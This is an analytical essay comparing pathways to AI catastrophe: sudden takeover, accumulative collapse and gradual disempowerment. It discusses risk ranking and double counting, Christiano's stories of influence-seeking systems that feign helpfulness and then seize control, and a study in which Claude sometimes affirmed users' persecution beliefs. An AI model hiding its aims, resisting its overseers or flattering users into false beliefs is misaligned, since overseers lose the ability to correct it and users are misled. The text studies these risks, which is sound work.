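| Would it happen without AI? | No | Depends on what the person could do alone | Possibly, but it is less likely |
| Usual label | Accident | Misuse | Structural |

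The misaligned system looks closest to the harm, but the scenario may leave out some intermediate steps. A system without robots of its own would have to buy materials and get someone to grow the pathogen. If it deceived a technician, her actions would add steps but no free decisions. If she knew what she was making, the catastrophe would partly be a case of misuse. If the developer had released the system without proper tests because a rival was about to release one, the catastrophe would also have a structural cause.

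When a person releases a pathogen made with AI's help, his choice comes between the AI and the deaths. Most people would blame him more than the AI's developer. But if he could not have completed an essential laboratory step without the model's help, the deaths depend on AI just as much as they would in an AI takeover. If he could have learned the same thing from a textbook, AI made no difference. The causal chain is equally long in both cases, so a company can't use its length to judge whether its model is dangerous.

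The nuclear scenario builds on a concern that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. Nuclear deterrence relies on each country being able to strike back after an attack. AI could help one country analyse enough data to find its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival might then fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and plan to launch them at the first warning. In a crisis, its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. Nobody would force them to launch, but they could no longer wait for better information. No AI system would need to take part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and said its plausibility remained to be seen.

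### When humans give every order

Some invented figures show how much of a risk can depend on AI in such a case. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war would be 0.5% a year without AI, and that the time pressure AI creates raises it to 0.75%. Then:

share of the risk that depends on AI = (0.75% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.75% = one third

A third of the total depends on AI, even though humans give every order. If the annual figures stayed the same for 30 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 20% with AI and 14% without it. That difference of about 6 percentage points exceeds Carlsmith's original 5% estimate for AI takeover by 2070. But his estimate was for an existential catastrophe, and many nuclear wars might not be existential. If one in ten were, AI's contribution would be about 0.6 percentage points. The nuclear pathway could therefore rank near the top among catastrophic harms but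 much lower among existential ones.

Investigators might be unable to tell whether a particular nuclear war would have happened without AI. They might find a false alarm, a frightened president and an order to launch, all of which could have occurred in 1983. AI could still have raised the overall risk of war, which would matter to a government deciding whether to use AI to track submarines.

The one-third figure is also a net figure. Suppose AI prevents some wars by recognising false alarms, which reduces the original 0.5% to 0.4%. If the total is still 0.75%, AI must be causing the other 0.35%, or 47% of the total. The net figure is the right one for deciding whether to ban all military AI, while the 47% is right for someone who could stop the harmful uses and keep the helpful ones.

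The calculation assumes that AI made war more likely, not just that somebody revised an estimate. Ord makes this distinction in a later discussion of climate change. Lower emissions have reduced the risk, whereas new evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than feared shows that the risk was smaller all along. Similarly, if analysts raised their estimate of nuclear risk from 0.5% to 0.75% because they found old faults in the warning systems, none of the increase would be due to AI.

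### Whether close pathways should rank higher

The cause of a harm is easier to establish when the pathway is close, which is one reason to give close pathways priority. This helps courts and regulators, and OpenAI requires an identifiable causal pathway before it tracks a risk. But a risk can be large even if nobody can trace individual cases to it. Doctors often can't prove that smoking caused a particular patient's heart attack, although they know that it causes many. The nearest cause can also be the wrong one to fix, a mistake made by commentators who blamed Uber's vision system. Clear attribution is a good reason to hold someone liable for a harm, but it is little help in estimating how likely the harm is.

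Another reason is that a chain with fewer uncertain steps has fewer places to fail. This holds if the steps are equally probable, but they often aren't. Two steps with a 20% chance each give a combined chance of 4%, while five steps with a 70% chance each give 17% (taking each figure as conditional on the earlier steps). Takeover also has several steps before the AI system acts. In Carlsmith's argument, three of the six premises come before any system seeks power. In the nuclear scenario, the weapons and rivalries already exist, so AI only has to make the danger worse.

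Long causal chains make it harder to estimate a pathway's probability, because each link adds room for error. That should widen the range of the estimate, not automatically lower it. Someone who thinks the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 20% has no reason to treat it as 1%.

The best argument for favouring close pathways is that people can often act on them sooner. A company can train its model to refuse questions about pathogens and then test whether it does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe answer that a longer chain offers more opportunities to intervene. In the nuclear case, a government could make its submarines harder to find, give its leaders more time to check a warning, or negotiate limits on tracking. Acting earlier in the chain can also reduce several dangers at once. For example, less rivalry between states could lower both the risk of nuclear war and the pressure to release unsafe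 AI.

Having more places to intervene doesn't make any of them easy, though. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If every country takes that position, its beliefs about what the others are doing can push it into using such weapons. To make international rules work, countries would have to agree on limits, monitor compliance and set credible penalties, with no world authority to impose them. Countries have sometimes managed this, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Close pathways may therefore deserve money first, but the reason for that should count in the estimate of what extra work would achieve, not in the estimate of how probable the pathways are.

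### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Upstream causes can be as important as the harms they lead to, but a list that includes both can count one catastrophe twice. If a race between AI developers leads one of them to release a misaligned system, and the system takes over, the catastrophe belongs under both "AI race" and "AI takeover."

The following figures are invented. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 end in an AI catastrophe. The table divides those 100 by the final harm and by whether the catastrophe would have happened without a race between developers.

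| Final harm | Would not have happened without the race | Would have happened anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Pandemic | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Nuclear war | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All catastrophes | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If takeover has a 5% chance, pandemic 3% and nuclear war 2%, and these don't overlap, the total chance of catastrophe is 10%. If a race contributes to 6 of those 10 percentage points, listing it as a fourth scenario would raise the total to 16% by counting those catastrophes twice. The race would also rank first. That ranking correctly shows which of the four would prevent the most catastrophes if it disappeared, but it is misleading about how humanity is most likely to end, because a race can lead to takeover and isn't an alternative to it.

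Even if the final harms were removed from the list, the causes couldn't safely be added up. Suppose 60 of the 100 catastrophes depend on the race and 70 depend on weak security at AI companies. Those numbers add up to 130, so at least 30 catastrophes must depend on both causes, and preventing either one would avoid them. Researchers can report how much the total would fall without each cause, as Ord did for great-power war, but they shouldn't treat the results as shares of a whole.

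The list that Saeri and colleagues used mixes causes and harms. The "war" scenario in the 2020 survey of researchers could also overlap with a race that makes takeover more likely. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe across their categories, and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

Double counting can also happen when a category's boundaries are unclear. Ord gave unaligned AI a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he focused on an AI system seizing control, but also mentioned a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. It is unclear which of these his figure includes, so a reader who adds her own estimate for gradual disempowerment might be filling a gap or counting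 the same futures twice.

To add up probabilities, researchers need to assign each possible catastrophe to exactly one category. They could sort catastrophes by final harm and record the earlier causes in separate columns, as in the table. A pandemic followed by a war needs a separate rule, because humanity might have recovered from either event alone. The simplest solution is to give that combination its own row.

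## Sudden takeover, accumulating damage and gradual disempowerment compared

Single-system takeover, accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment could all end in existential catastrophe. But they have different causes, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### The case for a sudden takeover

The classic argument for a sudden takeover starts with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. If that is right, an AI system won't necessarily become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

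Bostrom also argues, in his instrumental convergence thesis, that the same few things are useful for very different goals. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve it better if it keeps running and has more resources. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces a similar idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about "basic AI drives". Two examples illustrate how a system could do harm this way without hating anyone. The first, Bostrom's best-known, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people so that they can't switch it off, then turn their bodies into paperclips. In the second, which Kasirzadeh recounts and which is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, someone asks an AI system to prove a famous mathematical conjecture, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build the supercomputers it needs.

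These premises explain why a system might seek power, but not why it would succeed. The argument also depends on the system gaining a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. It might gain this lead through a feedback loop in which more computing power makes it more capable, and greater capability helps it find better ways to get computing power. With each round, people would become less able to intervene. In nature, growth like this usually runs into limits, as when predators run out of prey. The argument holds only if no such limit stops the AI system before its lead becomes decisive.

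The system's incentives also help explain why the takeover would be sudden. While people can still switch it off or retrain it, it does better by appearing helpful. Once it is strong enough to take control, it has much less reason to wait. People might see years of good behaviour and then lose control within days.

Each part of the argument leaves something to prove. If orthogonality holds, an intelligent system could have dangerous goals, but it doesn't follow that training tends to produce them. Instrumental convergence means power would often be useful, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that not every capable system must seek it. Much depends on the system and the constraints it operates under. The feedback loop might also slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts this possibility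 but treats it as too uncertain to rely on.

Anyone who expects AI to improve steadily in many places at once will find the decisive advantage the hardest premise to accept, because a system that is far ahead of humans may not be far ahead of its competitors. Without that premise, the others are still a reason to worry about AI systems that seek power, but not about a single system that suddenly takes over.

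Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe makes most sense as requiring a point of no return, which a slow pathway can have too. His wording seems to favour the sudden pathway, because he takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total, and says it must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh quotes this as an example of the conventional view that AI would cause an abrupt disaster. But if people lose influence over fifty years, there may be a decisive year after which they can no longer get it back, even if nobody notices at the time. Kasirzadeh acknowledges in a footnote that Ord himself described climate change as a threat that develops gradually and has a delayed onset.

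### Damage that adds up to a collapse

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, most of the disruptions that weaken society before the final trigger are usually discussed as ethical or social problems, such as misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

She considers these problems together because of ideas from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A small trading error can set off automatic responses across a financial market, and one failed power station can bring down others. Damage can also reinforce itself, as when governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance. Past some threshold, a small disturbance can suddenly change the whole system.

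She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, all of these have become serious:

- AI assistants adapt propaganda to each person, and there are so many convincing fakes that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
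- Criminals break into household devices such as smart refrigerators and combine them into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- Democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.
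- AI systems constantly collect personal data, and the authorities use them to single people out unfairly.

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash, and people riot. After years of fake content and propaganda, they don't trust their governments or one another, so order is hard to restore. AI errors that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to work together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

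Kasirzadeh distinguishes accumulating damage from a decisive takeover in three ways. It comes from many AI systems that each cause local problems, rather than from one superintelligence. It spreads through particular groups of connected institutions, whereas a superintelligence could reach almost everything. And it builds up as disruptions interact, perhaps with partial recoveries along the way, whereas a takeover accelerates in one direction and nothing corrects it.

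Her own scenario makes the contrast less clear. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but her trigger is an attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for any society. A bank failure or a regional blackout would have illustrated the hypothesis better, because a healthy society recovers from those. She could answer that an attack of that size was possible only because security had been getting worse for years, but it is still hard to tell how much of the collapse is due to the accumulated damage and how much to the attack.

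Like many arguments for takeover, the case for accumulative collapse relies on a detailed story. By the conjunction rule, the full MISTER scenario, which includes blackouts on three continents, is much less likely than the general claim that damage from AI could add up to a collapse. Anyone who discounts *AI 2027* because it is a gripping narrative has equal reason to discount the MISTER scenario.

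Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test the accumulative hypothesis with computer simulations. She also says there is no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis. Even if that is true, it isn't a reason to consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

### Two objections to the accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that a collapse of society isn't an existential catastrophe, because civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilisation. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

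This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent, which the objection also questioned. The pandemic spread almost everywhere, and then most economies recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. People live in many different places and conditions, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Survivors would need to rebuild only enough for humanity to have a worthwhile future, not today's institutions.

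Connectedness partly supports Kasirzadeh's argument, because if every region fails at once, none can send food and engineers to the others. She could also argue that the pathogens or wars in her scenario would prevent recovery, but she would have to explain why they would prevent it permanently. Her argument is more convincing about catastrophic harm than about existential catastrophe. She allows for this by mentioning a weaker version of the hypothesis that covers only catastrophic risk.

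The other objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the simple, elegant paperclip story leaves out most of how AI interacts with the world. A more realistic account would encourage people to monitor how harms combine and look for early warning signs.

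Kasirzadeh is right that a danger doesn't become less likely because it is hard to model. But regulators can use a realistic account only if they can work out from it what to measure and which results should worry them. She leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other work, and says that researchers still need methods for calculating how smaller risks combine. Until then, almost any bad news about AI could look like a step towards collapse, and it is unclear what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

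### How people could lose influence while everything works

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But these institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

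People have money to spend mainly because someone needs their labour. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI might do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, including any new tasks that appear. Companies that insisted on human managers would then lose business to companies that didn't. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, leaving workers even easier to replace.

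Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A harmful ideology could survive for a long time, but one that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most of a culture, a destructive idea could continue without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a fairly harmless early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations online, where they became training data for later models. People could then get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting.

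States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse orders. If most tax revenue came from AI companies and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which depend more on income such as oil revenue than on taxing their people, and so can be less responsive to them.

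This comparison supports the argument but also suggests a limit to it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it. Many states also pay pensions to people who no longer work. Laws and habits can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, people still do most of the work in these countries, including government and defence, so neither example shows what would happen if human work became unnecessary everywhere.

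Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to make up for the failure of another might just move the problem. Suppose the state taxed AI companies and shared the money among people who had lost their jobs. Citizens living on these payments would no longer fund the government, so power would shift from them to the government. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they see.

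The three can also make one another worse. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and weaker rules would then bring them more profit to spend on influence.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company replaces staff to cut costs, a government automates its army because a rival has done so, and a lonely man finds a chatbot more patient than his friends. Each system may do exactly what its user wants. The argument therefore doesn't depend on orthogonality or instrumental convergence, and being sure that AI systems will never have hostile goals isn't enough to reject it.

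Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever, thanks to investments or state payments, but they make fewer and fewer important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing and reaches more people than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the states where they live. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

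Relative disempowerment would not necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment, because a much richer economy could support everyone at little cost if whoever controlled it wanted to.

### Christiano's two stories of failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two related failures in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought AI catastrophe probably wouldn't match the usual picture, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

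One of Christiano's stories is about AI systems that pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether she would create the kind of society he wants. In the story, law enforcement systems make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and advisers manipulate investors into falsely believing that they are changing the world with their profits.

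For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the world becomes too complicated for them to do this without AI, and the systems that help them pursue simple measures too. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

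Christiano's story ends much like gradual disempowerment, but the cause is that AI systems pursue a poor substitute for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a problem that could remain even if every system followed its owner's wishes, because the owners would need other people less.

In Christiano's other story, many AI systems that have learned to seek influence take over. Developers train many possible systems and keep those that perform well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, because that gets it used. Testing whether systems seem honest and helpful may therefore favour those that are good at seeming so. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

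At first these systems are useful and cause little trouble. Companies, police forces and armies come to rely on them so heavily that society could not recover if many of them failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then causes some of them to fail, and those failures cause others. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the catastrophe. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", although he also imagines a version without violence, in which military leaders give an order and the automated army ignores it.

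This scenario is closer to Kasirzadeh's collapse, because it has a vulnerable society, a trigger and a series of failures. In both, the survivors would have to rebuild a ruined society, but in Christiano's they would also face capable AI systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. He can therefore explain why the loss would be permanent, which Kasirzadeh struggles to do. His explanation will convince only readers who accept that training could produce such systems.

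### Collapse needs a breakdown and disempowerment doesn't

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* combines the two slow pathways and defines them both the way Kasirzadeh defines accumulative collapse. But its example, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live, has no triggering event and is a form of absolute disempowerment.

| | Single-system takeover | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
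|---|---|---|---|
| Must an AI system seek power? | Yes | No | No |
| The years before | May seem normal, if the system hides its aims | Crises that become harder to recover from | May bring growth, less crime and better services |
| Trigger | The system becomes strong enough to win | A shock that a more resilient society would survive | None needed |
| What fails | Human control | Power supplies, markets and governments | Perhaps nothing except people's influence |
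| Who is in charge afterwards | The AI system | Perhaps nobody | AI-run institutions, perhaps with human leaders in name |

None of the three pathways determines whether people survive. A system that took power might leave them alive, and Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, each of which needs its own argument. On their account, handing decisions to AI becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose any realistic way to take the decisions back.

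Accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment have different warning signs. Blackouts, bank failures and falling trust could be warnings of accumulative collapse, but people could be losing influence in a country that has none of these problems. To detect disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how complex new laws have become.

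An action that reduces one of these risks can increase the other. Suppose a government lets AI run the power grid and blackouts become rare. This makes a collapse like the one in MISTER less likely, as long as the AI system doesn't fail everywhere at once. But after twenty years, few engineers may be left who can run the grid without it, which would make people more dependent on AI. A list with only one entry for "slow AI risks" wouldn't show this conflict. The government could reduce both risks by paying human crews to practise restoring power by hand, but it would be paying for staff that other countries do without.

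### Whether the pathways compete

Some pathways make others less likely. If an AI system takes over in 2032, people won't have another forty years in which to lose influence gradually. Christiano says very fast progress would make the future look more like the usual picture of takeover, because AI would be less likely to have spread widely through the economy first. A global collapse might prevent a takeover by shutting down the data centres and chip factories that advanced AI needs. Evidence that AI will improve slowly should therefore shift some probability from sudden takeover to the slower pathways.

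In other cases, one pathway makes another easier. Gradual handover, for example, could make it easier for AI to take over. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have no alternative to the system they had created, and it could stop them if they tried to reverse the changes.

Some invented figures show why this matters for a ranking. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people will hand most important work to AI. If they do, the chance of a takeover is 15%, and if they don't, it is 5%. Then:

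chance of takeover = (40% × 15%) + (60% × 5%) = 9%

An organisation that prevented people from handing over the work would cut the chance of takeover from 9% to 5%, even if it aimed only to prevent disempowerment. A ranking that credited it only with reducing disempowerment would therefore undervalue its work. This assumes that the handover causes the extra risk. If more capable AI independently made both handover and takeover more likely, preventing the handover would help less.

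A slow process can also end suddenly. Christiano expected that once influence-seeking systems became entrenched, a world of badly chosen measures could quickly turn into one where humans had lost all control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people might interrupt the process. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it, as if people would watch without resisting. As examples of resistance, he cites the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes by writers seeking protection from AI.

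Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it. Disempowerment might proceed quietly for decades before a revolution that seemed sudden. The conflict might even begin before very advanced AI existed, because people would react to the prospect of it. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity". A revolt could halt AI development, or governments could suppress the revolt and make the existing order even harder to change. He adds that AI systems might attempt a takeover during the conflict.

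His criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why they think resistance could fail. The loom breakers are a weak precedent for successful resistance, since Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such protests was often short-lived. But he is right that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say much about who would resist or how, which matters because a slow pathway is less dangerous if people can still correct its course.

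Mixed cases also make it hard to say which pathway a catastrophe took. Suppose people hand over the economy and the army to AI systems across thirty years, and the systems then seize control in an afternoon. Someone who looks at the final event will call this a takeover, while someone who asks when people could last have prevented it may call it gradual disempowerment. If a survey made experts choose between the two, experts with the same forecast could give different answers. Researchers could avoid this by asking separately how long the build-up would take and how it would end.

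The best responses to the pathways may conflict as well. For sudden takeover, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to the rules on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative collapse, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She thinks governments could combine the two. Gradual disempowerment complicates this plan, because the officials who monitor AI developers would probably want help from AI. If they handed over enough of the monitoring, the central authority would become another powerful institution that didn't need people.

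## Whether slow catastrophes leave time to correct course

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to work on AI takeover first and leave gradual disempowerment until later, even for someone who considers disempowerment a serious danger. Davidson argues that by the time people can see an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup coming, it may be too late to stop it, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Disempowerment would happen more gradually, so people could study it as it unfolded and respond much better than they could today, with powerful AI to help them.

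In his notes, which he calls very rough, he argues from likelihood as well as timing. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though developers have learned to build aligned AI (systems that do what people intend), are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If a forecaster has already lowered the probability of disempowerment because she expects people to correct it, lowering its priority again for that reason would count the same point twice. She can still lower its priority for a separate reason, that she thinks later work will achieve more than work today.

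For people to correct course, four things have to be true:

- They notice that they are losing influence.
- Enough of them agree that the loss is harmful.
- They still have the power to reverse it.
- Acting doesn't cost so much that nobody will go first.

### Speed, warning and reversibility

A slow change isn't always easy to notice or to undo. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Speed | Warning | Can people undo it? | Example |
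|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | Yes | A storm that forecasters predicted cuts off a town's electricity for a night |
| Fast | No | Yes | A faulty software update stops card payments for an afternoon |
| Fast | Yes | No | A volcano buries a town after weeks of tremors |
| Fast | No | No | An earthquake brings down a thousand-year-old temple |
| Slow | Yes | Yes, over decades | Chemicals thin the ozone layer until countries phase them out |
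| Slow | No | Yes | A vitamin deficiency builds up for months until a blood test reveals it |
| Slow | Yes | Hardly | Carbon dioxide warms the climate |
| Slow | No | No | Glaucoma destroys part of a patient's sight before she notices anything wrong |

Davidson's argument works if people would notice disempowerment and act in time, as they did with the thinning of the ozone layer. His critics think it is more likely to go unnoticed until the damage is permanent, as glaucoma often does, or to continue despite warnings, as global warming has even though scientists have urged governments to stop it for decades. OpenAI's test for the risks it tracks is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a slow harm can qualify if it can't be undone.

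What counts is how much time people have after they notice the problem:

time to spare = time until the point of no return − time until people notice − time they need to agree and act

A slower catastrophe can be more dangerous than a faster one if people take longer to notice it and act. Suppose disempowerment becomes irreversible after 25 years, but people notice it only after 18 and need another 10 to agree and act. They would be three years too late. In a faster version, it becomes irreversible after eight years, but a scandal alerts people after two and they act within another three, which leaves three years to spare.

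Gradual disempowerment might not be very slow. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" is relative to takeover scenarios and could mean only a few years. He also distinguishes the time when people die from the earlier time when humanity can no longer avoid that outcome. He quotes a researcher known as davidad, who expected human extinction to be 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control to be only one to five. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 40% chance that between 2030 and 2040 people would gradually hand over control in a way that led to extinction.

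These are personal guesses, and nobody has a method for identifying a point of no return in advance. But societies often respond slowly even to a danger they have measured. British researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but England did not ban smoking in indoor workplaces until 2007.

### Whether people would notice

Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers, who would tell them if their current policies would lead them to lose power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that growth and better public services could hide this loss of power. 80,000 Hours adds that the first people to hand decisions to AI would see it as a success. For example, a financial firm's AI traders might outperform its human ones, and a politician's AI adviser might help her win an election. Signs that these systems are drifting away from what people want might appear only after people depend on them.

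Truthful advice might also be hard to get. In Davidson's attempt at the best case against his own position, companies stop offering AI that is candid about the harm their products do, while users and governments choose systems that flatter them. He doubts that commercial pressure would be so strong, because AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, that accuracy might carry over to other subjects, and the companies' own employees would want the truth. His doubt is reasonable when the advice concerns next quarter's sales figures, which anyone can check, but less reassuring when it concerns who will hold power in thirty years.

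People also become worse at spotting a machine's mistakes once they stop doing the work themselves. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) summarises older research on automation that found this. Endsley and Kiris (1995) reported that operators left out of the loop by automation had more trouble detecting errors and stepping in than people who did the task by hand. Skitka and colleagues (1999) found that people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none.

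### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether AI is already weakening people's judgment. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and two of its four authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment.

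The researchers considered a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't match her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

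The most common severe risk was that a conversation would distort someone's picture of reality. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

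Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against her own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then saying "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

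Users who sent messages that Claude had drafted often regretted it immediately, but most users who adopted false beliefs kept believing them. People seem to notice harm when its consequences are quick and visible, and gradual disempowerment may have few consequences of that kind.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its model on such ratings could make the problem worse while its customers seemed happier. However, when they tested one of the scoring models Anthropic uses in training, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

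The increase is hard to interpret because Claude's users may have become more willing to discuss personal crises, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The severity ratings are also rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person grows more dependent over months.

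More basically, the study measures something different from gradual disempowerment, which Sharma and colleagues say could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they studied. If everyone in a country had accurate beliefs and acted on their own values, but AI systems did all the work and made all the laws, a study like this would find nothing wrong.

### Whether people would agree that it is harmful

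Some people who noticed the change would welcome it. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Collins notes that research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject has shown that statistical prediction can outperform human judgment in some areas. He wants more decisions handed to AI for that reason, but he also worries that competition could remove people from decisions altogether.

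In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the industrial revolution, which reduced the aristocracy's influence without most people regretting it.

One objection concerns whom the AI would be aligned with. The word "aligned" sounds reassuring partly because it doesn't specify this. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit considered a government whose AI systems serve the state as an institution. The officials in charge might then do little more than approve the systems' decisions. If the systems instead serve the president personally, the country is moving towards dictatorship.

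Another objection is that a handover may be irreversible even if it leads to good decisions, whereas a patient who lets a surgeon operate can choose a different surgeon next time. Barnett's comparison also leaves out that the aristocrats, though they lost their privileges, remained citizens of a country that other people ran and could work for a living. If AI does all the work, people who lose their influence may have nothing similar to fall back on.

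It is still unclear whether handing control to AI would be bad. 80,000 Hours accepts that a world run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, and says the risk is that people hand over control unintentionally and in a way few would endorse. But reasonable disagreement about this uses up the time available to correct course. If half the population thinks AI judges are fairer than human ones, a campaign to bring back human judges may take decades, whichever side is right.

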